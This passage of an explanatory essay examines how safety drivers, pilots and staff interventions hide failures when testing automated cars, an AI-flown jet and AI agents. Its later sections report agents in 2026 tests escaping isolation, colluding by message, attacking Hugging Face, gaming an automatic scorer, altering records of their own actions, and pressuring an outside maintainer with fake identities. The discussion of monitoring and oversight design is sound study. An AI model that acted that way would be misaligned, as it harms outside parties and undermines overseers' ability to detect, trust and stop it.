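Most of these experiments lasted hours and included far more errors than a good system would make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics that found less sign of doctors copying AI. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help from those of specialists who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors missed.

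A count of the errors people miss in ordinary work over several months, at the system's real error rate, would settle the matter. The grants office could have experts redo a random sample of files without seeing the system's marks or the screener's decisions. Comparing the experts' answers with both would show which of the system's errors the screener had missed. Repeating this in the first, third and sixth months would show whether she was getting worse. If some screeners, chosen at random, started using the system six months later than the others, the office could also separate the system's effect from that of a busy season, which the Polish study could not do.

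The number of files needed depends mainly on how rare the errors are. To estimate a miss rate m to within w, with 95 percent confidence, the office needs about 1.96²·m(1−m)/w² errors. For a miss rate of 20 percent and a margin of 10 points, that is 62 errors. If the system gets 5 percent of files wrong, the experts have to redo about 1,240 files. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, they have to redo about 62,000, which is more than five years of applications for an office that receives 1,000 a month. The office would have to pool its results with other offices that use the same system, and the developer would have to leave the system unchanged while they counted.

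## What a tester's intervention hides

When a safety driver takes the wheel during a test of a driverless car, the car stops following the software's plan, and nobody sees whether that plan would have ended in a crash. An office where a screener changes the system's marks can avoid this problem by keeping the originals, which let it check what would have happened if the screener had left them alone.

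The company may then credit the software for safety that the driver provided. In a hypothetical example, a company tests its car for one million miles. The car crashes once, and safety drivers take control 100 times. Engineers reconstruct these interventions and conclude that 20 of them prevented a crash. By that estimate, the car would have crashed 21 times without a driver. If ordinary motorists crash four times per million miles on the same roads, the test makes the car look four times as safe as they are, although it would be about five times as dangerous on its own.

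A driver can also cause a crash by taking over, for example by swerving into a parked car. Let C be the number of recorded crashes, P the number that drivers prevented, D the number they caused and M the distance in millions of miles. The estimated crash rate without the driver is

U = (C + P − D) / M

In the example, this is (1 + 20 − 0) / 1 = 21.

The drivers there failed to prevent one crash in 21, a miss rate of about 5 percent. A much better car that would crash only twice per million miles without intervention would also record one crash per million miles if its drivers failed to prevent half of those crashes. When the recorded crash rate falls from one year to the next, the software may have improved, or the drivers may have become more alert.

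### Reconstructing a takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the reconstruction method used by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The paper covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel.

1. They took the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with its sensor recordings.
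2. They ran the software version that the car was using that day and simulated where it would have driven over the next few seconds.
3. They compared the simulated path with the recorded movements of other road users. If the positions never overlapped, they counted no contact.
4. If the positions did overlap, they used a model of human collision avoidance to simulate how the other person would have braked or swerved, after a realistic delay.
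5. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity of the impact from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

Schwall and colleagues explain the fourth step with the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the recording, the vehicle behind never slows, so the simulated car, which does slow, appears to be hit from behind. If the car had really kept slowing, the driver behind would probably have braked.

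Every step depends on an assumption. The simulated car must brake and steer like the real one, which Waymo checked on a closed course, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The sensor recordings come from the path the operator drove, so they match what the simulated car would sense less closely as it moves away from that path. The check for overlaps can also miss a crash. If a cyclist stops because the operator sounded the horn, the recording shows a stationary cyclist, and the simulated car may pass safely in front of someone who would have kept going without the horn.

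The hardest assumption is how other people would have reacted. Waymo's published results use one fixed response for each situation, though real drivers vary in how quickly they react. Engineers could instead estimate the probability that each takeover prevented a crash and add up the probabilities. If, in the invented case, that probability was 70 percent for each of the 20 takeovers that looked like crashes and 15 percent for each of the other 80, the drivers would have prevented about 14 + 12 = 26 crashes. The crash rate without them would then be 27 per million miles, not 21.

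Schwall and colleagues call these simulations "informative, but not definitive". Still, the simulations added 29 contacts to the 18 that actually happened, bringing Waymo's count of contacts of any kind to 47.

| Type of contact | Happened | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, typically at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, both vehicles going the same way | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
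| Total | 18 | 29 |

Operators could apparently do little about a car that hit them from behind, but they prevented nearly all the angled collisions. An engineer who saw only the contacts that happened would conclude that the main problem was other people running into the back of the car. The angled collisions were almost as common and included five of the eight most severe events. (Waymo points out that other road users broke rules or made errors in nearly every event, including all eight of the most severe.)

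The best check on a reconstruction is to let the car drive without an operator and see whether it has as many contacts as predicted. With operators aboard, Waymo's cars had about 3 contacts per million miles, or 7.5 when simulated contacts are included. They also drove 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel and had one contact, in which another car rear-ended a Waymo car. At 7.5 per million miles, about half a contact would be expected over that distance. The one contact is consistent with that rate, but also with any rate from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles, so it barely tests the reconstruction. These figures are for Waymo's 2019 software and can't be used to judge its current cars.

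### Why counts of takeovers mislead

Counting takeovers is easier than reconstructing what would have happened without them, but the count is a poor measure of how many contacts testers prevented. Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9 percent of takeovers would not have led to any contact. Since 27 takeovers led to contact in simulation but not in reality, there must have been over 27,000 takeovers in all, around a thousand times the number of prevented contacts.

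Comparing companies by how often their drivers intervene is also unreliable. Suppose one company's drivers intervene 100 times in a million miles and prevent 20 crashes, while another's intervene 30 times over the same distance and prevent 25. The second company's car is more dangerous, even though its count is lower. A company can also lower its count by testing on empty roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the test more dangerous. Drivers who aren't watching the road also lower the count, because they miss problems that should make them intervene.

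California used to require companies to file annual reports of takeovers, which it called disengagements, but it dropped the requirement in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine and precautionary interventions. Manufacturers must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

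The new rules also cover hard braking, vehicles that get stuck, collisions and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company's reporting requirements depend on its permit type, as Inside Global Tech notes, and some provisions take effect later than others.

The change removes a misleading number, but a count of system failures doesn't measure prevented crashes either. A sensor can fail on an empty road, where a takeover prevents no crash. Software can also misjudge a situation while every component works normally, and it is unclear whether the department would call that a malfunction. The most important case of such a misjudgment happened in Arizona eight years earlier.

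### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

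| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classes her as a bicycle directly in its path and holds back braking for one second |
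| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into its path. Its designers also hadn't planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the system still could not avoid a crash within its braking limit after that second, it would not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver in such an emergency, but the system did not warn her when the delay began. When the alarm sounded, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

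The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time. Phone records show that a television programme was streaming to the driver's phone throughout the trip. The driver spent 34 percent of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds.

The board gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had removed the second person from each car a few months earlier so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom checked the footage,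 and investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed this driver's.

Uber's earlier record showed little sign of the fault. Its cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, its whole test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents under automated control. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions, a type that Waymo's operators also seldom prevented. In one of the other four, a driver who took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle hit a parked car.

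Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Attentive drivers had probably compensated many times for the software's weakness in handling these pedestrians, though a count of crashes can't show how often. If Uber had reconstructed those encounters, it might have found the fault before anyone died.

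If the driver had looked up and braked in time, the takeover might not have been reportable under California's 2026 definition. The system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip because it was operating as designed.

The board's report also describes what another safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, could have done. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with this system switched on and varied how the woman walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had switched the Volvo system off during automated driving to prevent interference between it and Uber's own system.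 After the crash, Uber found a way to run both.

### An AI flies a fighter

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that can fly under experimental software. DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School put AI programs in control of it from December 2022 and, in September 2023, flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Trained pilots supervised the AI, and an automatic system could also cut it off. The Air Force's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

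The testers had prepared carefully. The AI learned in billions of simulations, where it regularly beat human pilots, but it had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In the air, the AI flew defensive manoeuvres before attacking ones.

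Besides the safety pilots, the aircraft had "safety trips" that monitored over 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. If the aircraft approached a limit, the system would disengage the AI, steady the aircraft and hand control to the safety pilot. A count of pilot interventions would therefore leave out any time the system disengaged the AI without a pilot touching the switch.

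Josh Wallin of CNAS gives a different account of the same programme in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He says that when the AI moved from simulation to a real aircraft, the test pilots shut it off over many of the novel behaviours that had excited its developers. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) seems to conflict with this, as it reports that the pilots aboard never had to take over flying. Both could be true if the pilots sometimes chose to end a run without having to, or if Wallin was describing different flights, but the published accounts don't show whether either explanation is right.

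Wallin's version shows that an intervention can hide a success as well as a failure. The pilots may have prevented accidents, or they may have stopped manoeuvres that were safe but no human would have tried. They had reason to be strict. Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the school, told Defense One (2024) that trust in the programme meant compliance with the established norms for flying. A pilot who enforces those norms will stop some good manoeuvres, and only a reconstruction could show which ones.

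Even a perfect record over the 21 test flights the Air Force reports would be limited evidence. If each flight were an independent trial of the same system, 21 without an intervention would support a claim that at least 87 percent of flights need none. But the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights, so it was not testing the same system throughout. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, said its purpose was to show that such AI could be tested safely. The flights are much better evidence for that than for the safety of flying the AI without a pilot.

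### Robotaxis with monitors aboard

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using self-driving cars with a human monitor inside. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla at first reported that one of those two, a July 2025 crash, had caused only property damage, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

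NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes, but the count doesn't include crashes that a human monitor prevents. Electrek (2026), a trade site, argues that the monitors presumably prevented further crashes, so the cars would do worse without them.

That argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is unknown. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*, Tesla moved its monitors from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, where they can stop the car but are less able to steer it away from a crash. They may therefore prevent fewer crashes than Waymo's operators did, and a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision. To estimate how the cars would perform without monitors, an outsider would need the crash reports, the miles driven, and a reconstruction of each intervention.

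### Testing without the masking

One way to avoid the problem is to let a person drive while the software runs silently, receiving the same sensor data and choosing what it would do without controlling the car. Its mistakes endanger nobody, and a company could collect data from thousands of ordinary drivers. Silent running is especially good for testing perception. Uber could have used it to learn that its software kept changing how it classified a person crossing the road.

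Running the software in the background while a person drives works much less well for testing how the software drives. Once the software chooses a different speed or lane from the driver, the recording no longer shows what it would have faced, because the car would have been somewhere else a second later. Engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened, as they do after a takeover, but far more often, because the software and the driver differ all the time. The software also never has to recover from its own small errors, because the driver keeps the car in a sensible position.

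On a closed track, the car can follow its own plan to the end, and if the plan is wrong, the car hits a dummy. Testers can repeat a dangerous scene until they understand it. But they must first think of the scene, and a dummy on rails doesn't hesitate or turn back as a pedestrian might. Tracks are most useful for checking particular claims, such as how hard the car brakes or whether a reconstruction was right.

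Removing the safeguard in stages is the only one of these methods that shows how the car performs by itself among real people. It also exposes them to any fault that earlier tests missed, so each stage has to be small. By early 2020, Waymo's service around Phoenix provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and 5 to 10 percent of them had nobody behind the wheel. According to Electrek, Tesla had one car without a monitor in March 2026, confined to a small part of its Austin service area.

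| Method | Danger to the public from the system | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver with reconstruction | Low if the driver is alert | Which takeovers prevented a crash | Depends on simulated reactions |
| Silent running | None | What the software perceives | The software never faces the results of its choices |
| Closed track | None | Behaviour in a chosen emergency | Testers must think of the emergency |
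| Staged removal | Real, but limited | How the system does by itself | Slow, and mistakes can injure people |

These methods work best in sequence. Silent running finds faults in perception cheaply, and track tests check the repairs and the reconstruction model. Driving with a safety driver then exposes the system to situations that nobody thought to stage. Uber also reduced its safeguards in stages when it removed the second operator, but it did so because it wanted to run more cars. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour.

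### Evidence before the person leaves

California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service. For cars, each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles. The car in the invented case, which would crash 21 times per million miles without safety drivers, has about a 95 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles with them and not crashing. Even without them, it has a 35 percent chance. The minimum distance therefore filters out very little. Regulators have to rely on the other main requirement, a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

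That argument should start from the estimated crash rate without the driver, and every crash found by reconstruction should count as if it had happened. If a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the car crashes fewer than four times per million miles, the distance needed depends on how many crashes the test records or reconstructs.

| Crashes, recorded or reconstructed | Miles needed |
|---|---|
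| 0 | 0.75 million |
| 1 | 1.19 million |
| 2 | 1.57 million |
| 5 | 2.63 million |

As in the depot's trials of its supervisors, the company has to set the length of the test in advance. It should also allow for errors in the reconstruction. If track tests suggest that the method misses one would-be crash in three, the company should multiply the number it finds by 1.5. Someone independent should also reconstruct a sample of the takeovers, because the company chooses the model of human reactions and gains from a favourable one.

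The evidence also has to apply to the software that will drive without a person. After an update, engineers can run the new version on stored takeovers, and Waymo keeps a library of them for this purpose. But Schwall and colleagues warn that new software may do misleadingly well on old takeovers, because its developers have already learned from them. After a major update, developers should therefore collect new miles with a safety driver.

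Before removing the driver, the company must also replace what the driver did. In Tempe, that would have meant a brake that could act by itself. On the X-62A, the safety trips still rely on a pilot to fly the aircraft after they disengage the AI. The company should list the hazards that drivers handled during the test, give each one an automatic response, and test that response with the driver told not to intervene, on a track if the hazard is dangerous. This is also the best way to find out whether the drivers were doing something nobody had written down.

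The first driverless miles should then be few and slow, with a rule set beforehand for when to stop. California's regulator can limit a company's fleet size, speed, area and weather conditions, so it could attach such a rule to a permit. If people in a control room rescue a driverless car from a mistake, the company should log and reconstruct that too, because a remote rescue leaves the same gap in the evidence as a rescue by someone in the car.

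## Whether people can supervise tests of AI agents

A safety driver watches one self-driving car and can see the road ahead, but an AI agent may work on a task for hours, and a developer may run thousands of copies at once. Testers follow the agents mainly through written records, which can grow faster than anyone can read them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours of agent work per person per day. A researcher who spent her whole day checking this work would have 19 minutes for each hour of it, and if she spent only one hour a day, she would have less than two and a half minutes.

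### Human help in an agent's score

OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours, a person had intervened at least once. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, which could bias the success rates in either direction.

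These figures come from daily work, where human help is normal. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction. The figures are misleading only if someone reads them as a measure of what the agent can do by itself.

Suppose agents completed 60 of 100 tasks, and people intervened in 33 of those 60. The agents completed the other 27 without help, and they might have completed some of the 33 without it too. Their unaided score is therefore between 27 and 60, provided that no intervention turned a success into a failure. In general, if s is the success rate and h is the share of successes that involved help, the unaided rate is between s(1−h) and s.

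Testers can narrow this range by saving the agent's state just before each intervention and letting a copy continue without the person. If the copies finish 11 of the 33 tasks, the unaided score is 38. Engineers do something similar when they work out what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over, but they have to guess how other road users would have reacted. In a sealed computer environment, testers can see what the copy of the agent does, and they can run it several times.

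Testers should also record what the person did, because a count of interventions treats "Yes, carry on" the same as "the fault is in line 40", although only the second gives the agent part of the solution. A fairer method is to give every agent the same kind of help at the same point and report its scores with and without that help, as the Upwork study did.

Scores obtained without human help can mislead too. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents tasks that required exploiting software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that within hours the agents had a general way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. They believe that OpenAI's automatic scorer would have accepted those answers. The agents had also helped one another, although OpenAI meant each to work alone. Before anyone reports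 such a score, a person needs to take a sample of the answers and check how the agents got them.

### Who was watching in July

During the same tests, agents gained access to the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, so safety depended on keeping the agents isolated and on staff noticing if the isolation failed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence of events.

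| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
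| 5 July | Agents had overloaded and compromised a shared internal service | Responders opened a security incident and began repairs |
| 7 July | The repaired service was running | Staff resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | No sign that they connected with the attack on Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual account activity | They began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
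| 20 July | Evidence of a link to Hugging Face | They informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

On 19 July, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first stop. During that time, agents gained further control of OpenAI's own research systems. But a faster response that day could not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had first run commands on its servers nearly eight days before the alert.

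Hugging Face had itself noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Responders investigated the alert of 27 June, traced it to the right test and judged that the test could go on, so this was not simply a case of inattention. Agents doing hacking tasks may set off security alarms even when they behave as intended, which makes an alarm during such a test hard to interpret. The sighting in late May is harder to excuse, since using forbidden internet access is a breach whatever the task.

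The repair on 5 July also removed a sign of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the service cleared the agents' messages as a side effect. Staff had fixed the faults they knew about, but the agents still had the same tendencies and regained internet access on 8 July. Similarly, a safety driver who takes over from a self-driving car can hide a fault in it.

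Most of this account of the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

### More than people can read

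About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Reading the messages and files at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days. OpenAI would have needed about five people reading day and night to keep up over those five days.

The agents' full transcripts are far longer. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300, and many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading all of them would take that person more than 30 working years.

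Supervisors can find a common behaviour by reading a random sample of transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, and 1,200 of them (4 percent) were exchanging messages, a supervisor who checked 74 transcripts at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those agents, because 0.96⁷⁴ is just under 0.05. But a few hours after the first message, only about 50 agents had joined, and she would have had to check about 1,800 transcripts for the same chance. Random checks would probably have found the messages only after the practice had spread.

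Computers therefore have to do most of the reading. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

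AI reviewers also make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The reviewing agents also often repeated the attacking agents' account of events without questioning it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, so it may have been a poor judge of the attackers' conduct. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had. In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of some of their own actions, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues think that people with enough time would have avoided most of the AI reviewers' errors, but that no one could have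 done the investigation in six days without AI.

OpenAI already had programs that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident in detail. New driving software can likewise do misleadingly well on old takeovers that its developers have already studied. A better test of the programs would use incidents that their developers have not seen.

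### Half an hour to decide

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and it pages someone at any hour if the alert is severe. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers. If a monitor had flagged the first command and staff had used the full hour, they would have had about 12 hours left to stop the agents. That is much longer than the depot supervisor's 8 seconds, but it depends on the monitor flagging the activity at once.

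The rule also changes what staff have to prove. In June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. This will cause some needless pauses, and if managers complain about them, staff may start declaring doubtful alerts false to beat the deadline.

A decision to stop also takes time to carry out. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests of a given type and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. This system matters most at night, when the person on call may be asleep.

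### A maintainer outside the test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later that month. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking challenge and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

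Here too, recognising the problem took much longer than responding to it. AISI began an investigation within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, but the activity had started on 25 July, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

AISI might have noticed sooner if it had checked a small batch of runs before starting the rest. About one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. If every run had been equally likely to include one, a first batch of 20 would have had about an 82 percent chance of containing at least one. The actual chance depends on which models ran first, because one model took most of these actions. Checking in batches would slow the test down, though only at the beginning if each batch were larger than the last.

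In one test, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that they created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the AI Security Institute knows of no resulting harm. The maintainer had no role in the test, but the code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval.

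Supervising an agent that puts pressure on its reviewer is harder than the grants screener's job, because the grants system makes mistakes but doesn't try to persuade her to accept them. This pressure can raise the reviewer's miss rate, so tests with ordinary planted errors may underestimate it. Testers could include some planted errors that come with a persuasive message or a false claim that a colleague has already approved the change.

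According to Out-Law, one possible cause is that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. Clearer instructions take little effort and may prevent some incidents, but they are not enough, because some of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway.

### Stopping a run or watching it

When staff stop a run, they protect other people but do not learn what the agent would have done next. After the July attack, METR wanted investigators to ask whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder. That question was outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI. They also could not experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it.

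Staff can avoid part of this loss by saving the state of the agents and their computers before shutting everything down. Later, they can let copies of the agents continue in a sealed environment with imitation websites and companies. But the imitations may not convince the agents, and the new environment must be more secure than the one that failed. If many agents were working together, staff must also save them all at the same moment, or the copies will not face the same situation as the originals.

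If an agent is already affecting outsiders, staff should stop it at once, even if they have not had time to save anything. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and whatever OpenAI might have learned by watching for another hour would not have justified letting the intrusion continue. If the effects are confined to the testers' own computers, staff can reasonably choose to watch for longer. They should set a time limit before the test begins, because curiosity can tempt them to keep extending it.

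Stopped runs also make the agent's score less certain. Suppose staff stop 10 of 122 runs and the agent solves the challenge in 50 of the other 112, or 45 percent. If all 10 stopped runs would have failed, the score for all 122 runs is 41 percent, and if all 10 would have succeeded, it is 49 percent. Testers should report that range and count the 10 stopped runs as safety failures.

Stopping work on one model may not give supervisors less to watch, because researchers can move to experiments on other models, which also need supervision. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a newer model, and the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. According to OpenAI, researchers made up for about 85 percent of that fall by moving computing power to other models.

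### Which actions a person should approve

The strictest form of supervision is to have a person approve every action before the agent takes it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and 20 of them either reach someone outside the test or cannot be undone. Reviewing all 1,000 at 15 seconds each would take more than four hours. Reviewing only the 20, at two minutes each, would take 40 minutes and give the reviewer time to think about each one.

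Reviewing fewer requests may also help her stay alert, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, though people might do better with two minutes for each request.

Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends the narrower approach, in which people approve code changes and external communications. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review actions that need special permission, then block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on its own product, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

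Requiring a person to approve only some of an agent's actions has two weaknesses. First, a series of steps can do harm even if each looks harmless, and a person who sees only the last step may not understand what she is approving. Second, someone has to decide in advance which actions could reach outside the test, and may miss some. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test that was supposed to have no internet access, so requiring approval for outside contact would have worked only if it had covered routes that nobody knew about.

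Narrow approval also becomes unmanageable when a test runs many copies of an agent. If 1,200 agents each made 20 requests, a person spending two minutes on each request would need 800 hours. In a sealed test, no agent should need to contact the outside world, so testers can set any attempt to trigger an alarm and stop the run automatically. If the test requires internet access, as AISI's did, testers can let agents read approved websites freely and require permission before an agent sends a message, uploads a file or changes anything.

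A person can then decide whether to restart a stopped run. This suits human judgement better than approving a stream of commands, because the run stays stopped while the person thinks. OpenAI had this opportunity between 5 and 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Whoever approves a restart should also receive every earlier report about the same agents, and should ask both why the agents behaved as they did and which faults staff have repaired.

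Organisations can test their supervisors with drills. OpenAI is adding automated checks of its controls, but these do not show how the person on call will respond. A tester could have a scripted agent contact a dummy company at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then time how long staff take to notice, decide what to do and stop the agent. As with the depot's supervisors, 29 successful drills in a row would support a claim that staff succeed at least 90 percent of the time. At one drill a fortnight, that would take more than a year, and by then the staff would be supervising different models.
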